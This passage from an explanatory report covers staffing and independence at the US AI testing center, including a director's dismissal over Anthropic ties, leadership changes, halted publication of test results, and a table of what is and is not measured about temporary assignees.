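The two accounts differ less on timing than they seem to, because onboarding can continue during someone's first days at work. They disagree on who made the decision and why. The motive in the Post's version fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. But the Post's sources were anonymous, and the department did not confirm their explanation. The Associated Press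 later wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days", and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his Anthropic ties.

Neither account suggests that Burns broke an ethics rule. Disclosure forms and recusal are meant to manage conflicts of interest, and they can't help a recruit whose former employer has fallen out with the White House. After such a dismissal, a researcher on leave would have a job to return to, while one who had resigned might have lost a salary and unvested shares. But a promised job at Anthropic would have given officials a stronger reason to object.

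### Later changes at the US center

Fall also stayed only briefly. On 20 July 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he was resigning after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had introduced him simply as "the next Director".

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November. A researcher who began a one-year assignment in mid-April would have worked under three heads by the end of July.

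The center had also stopped publishing its test results. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser about reports that the center had been told to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Shortly before, an executive order had given other agencies, including the National Security Agency, a role in AI security.

In a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House or the technology industry could influence the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

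The report does not show that anyone changed a test result. But when the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot easily check whether the White House or a tester with company ties has interfered. The lack of publications could also discourage academics from working there, since they may be unable to show future employers what they did.

### Which results anyone has measured

Agencies have measured what is easy to count, especially the number of people assigned and their cost. The table compares those figures with what is still unknown about the AI institutes.

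| Outcome | Best available measurement | What is missing for AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled | GAO counted 519 incoming IPA assignees at four agencies over five years; OPM reported about 500 Tech Force engineers in November 2026 | A full count of assignees at either institute, with their home employers |
| Cost | Several comparisons of NSF rotators with permanent staff | A similar comparison for model testers |
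| People retained | 14 of 33 NSF employees left without completing the service they owed after outward assignments | How many temporary recruits stay, return home or join a developer |
| Benefit to the home employer | Kolympiris and colleagues measured extra grants for rotators' departments | What companies gain from staff who return |
| Research produced | The UK institute counts the models it has tested | How much of the work depends on temporary staff |
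| Influence on findings | Reviews of individual NSF grants after a conflict came to light | Any comparison of testers with and without company ties |

The last gap matters most for the dispute over company researchers. Critics can cite a tester's shares or former job, and supporters the serious weaknesses that former company staff have found, but neither kind of evidence shows whether company ties make testers more lenient on average.

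An institute could study whether ties to AI companies affect its evaluations by giving the same model to two teams, one that includes people with such ties and one that does not. It would compare the weaknesses each team found, how long they searched and how serious they rated the results. The teams would need similar skills, or the institute might mistake the effects of inexperience for those of independence. It would also need to repeat the exercise across several models, which would take a lot of scarce specialists' time.
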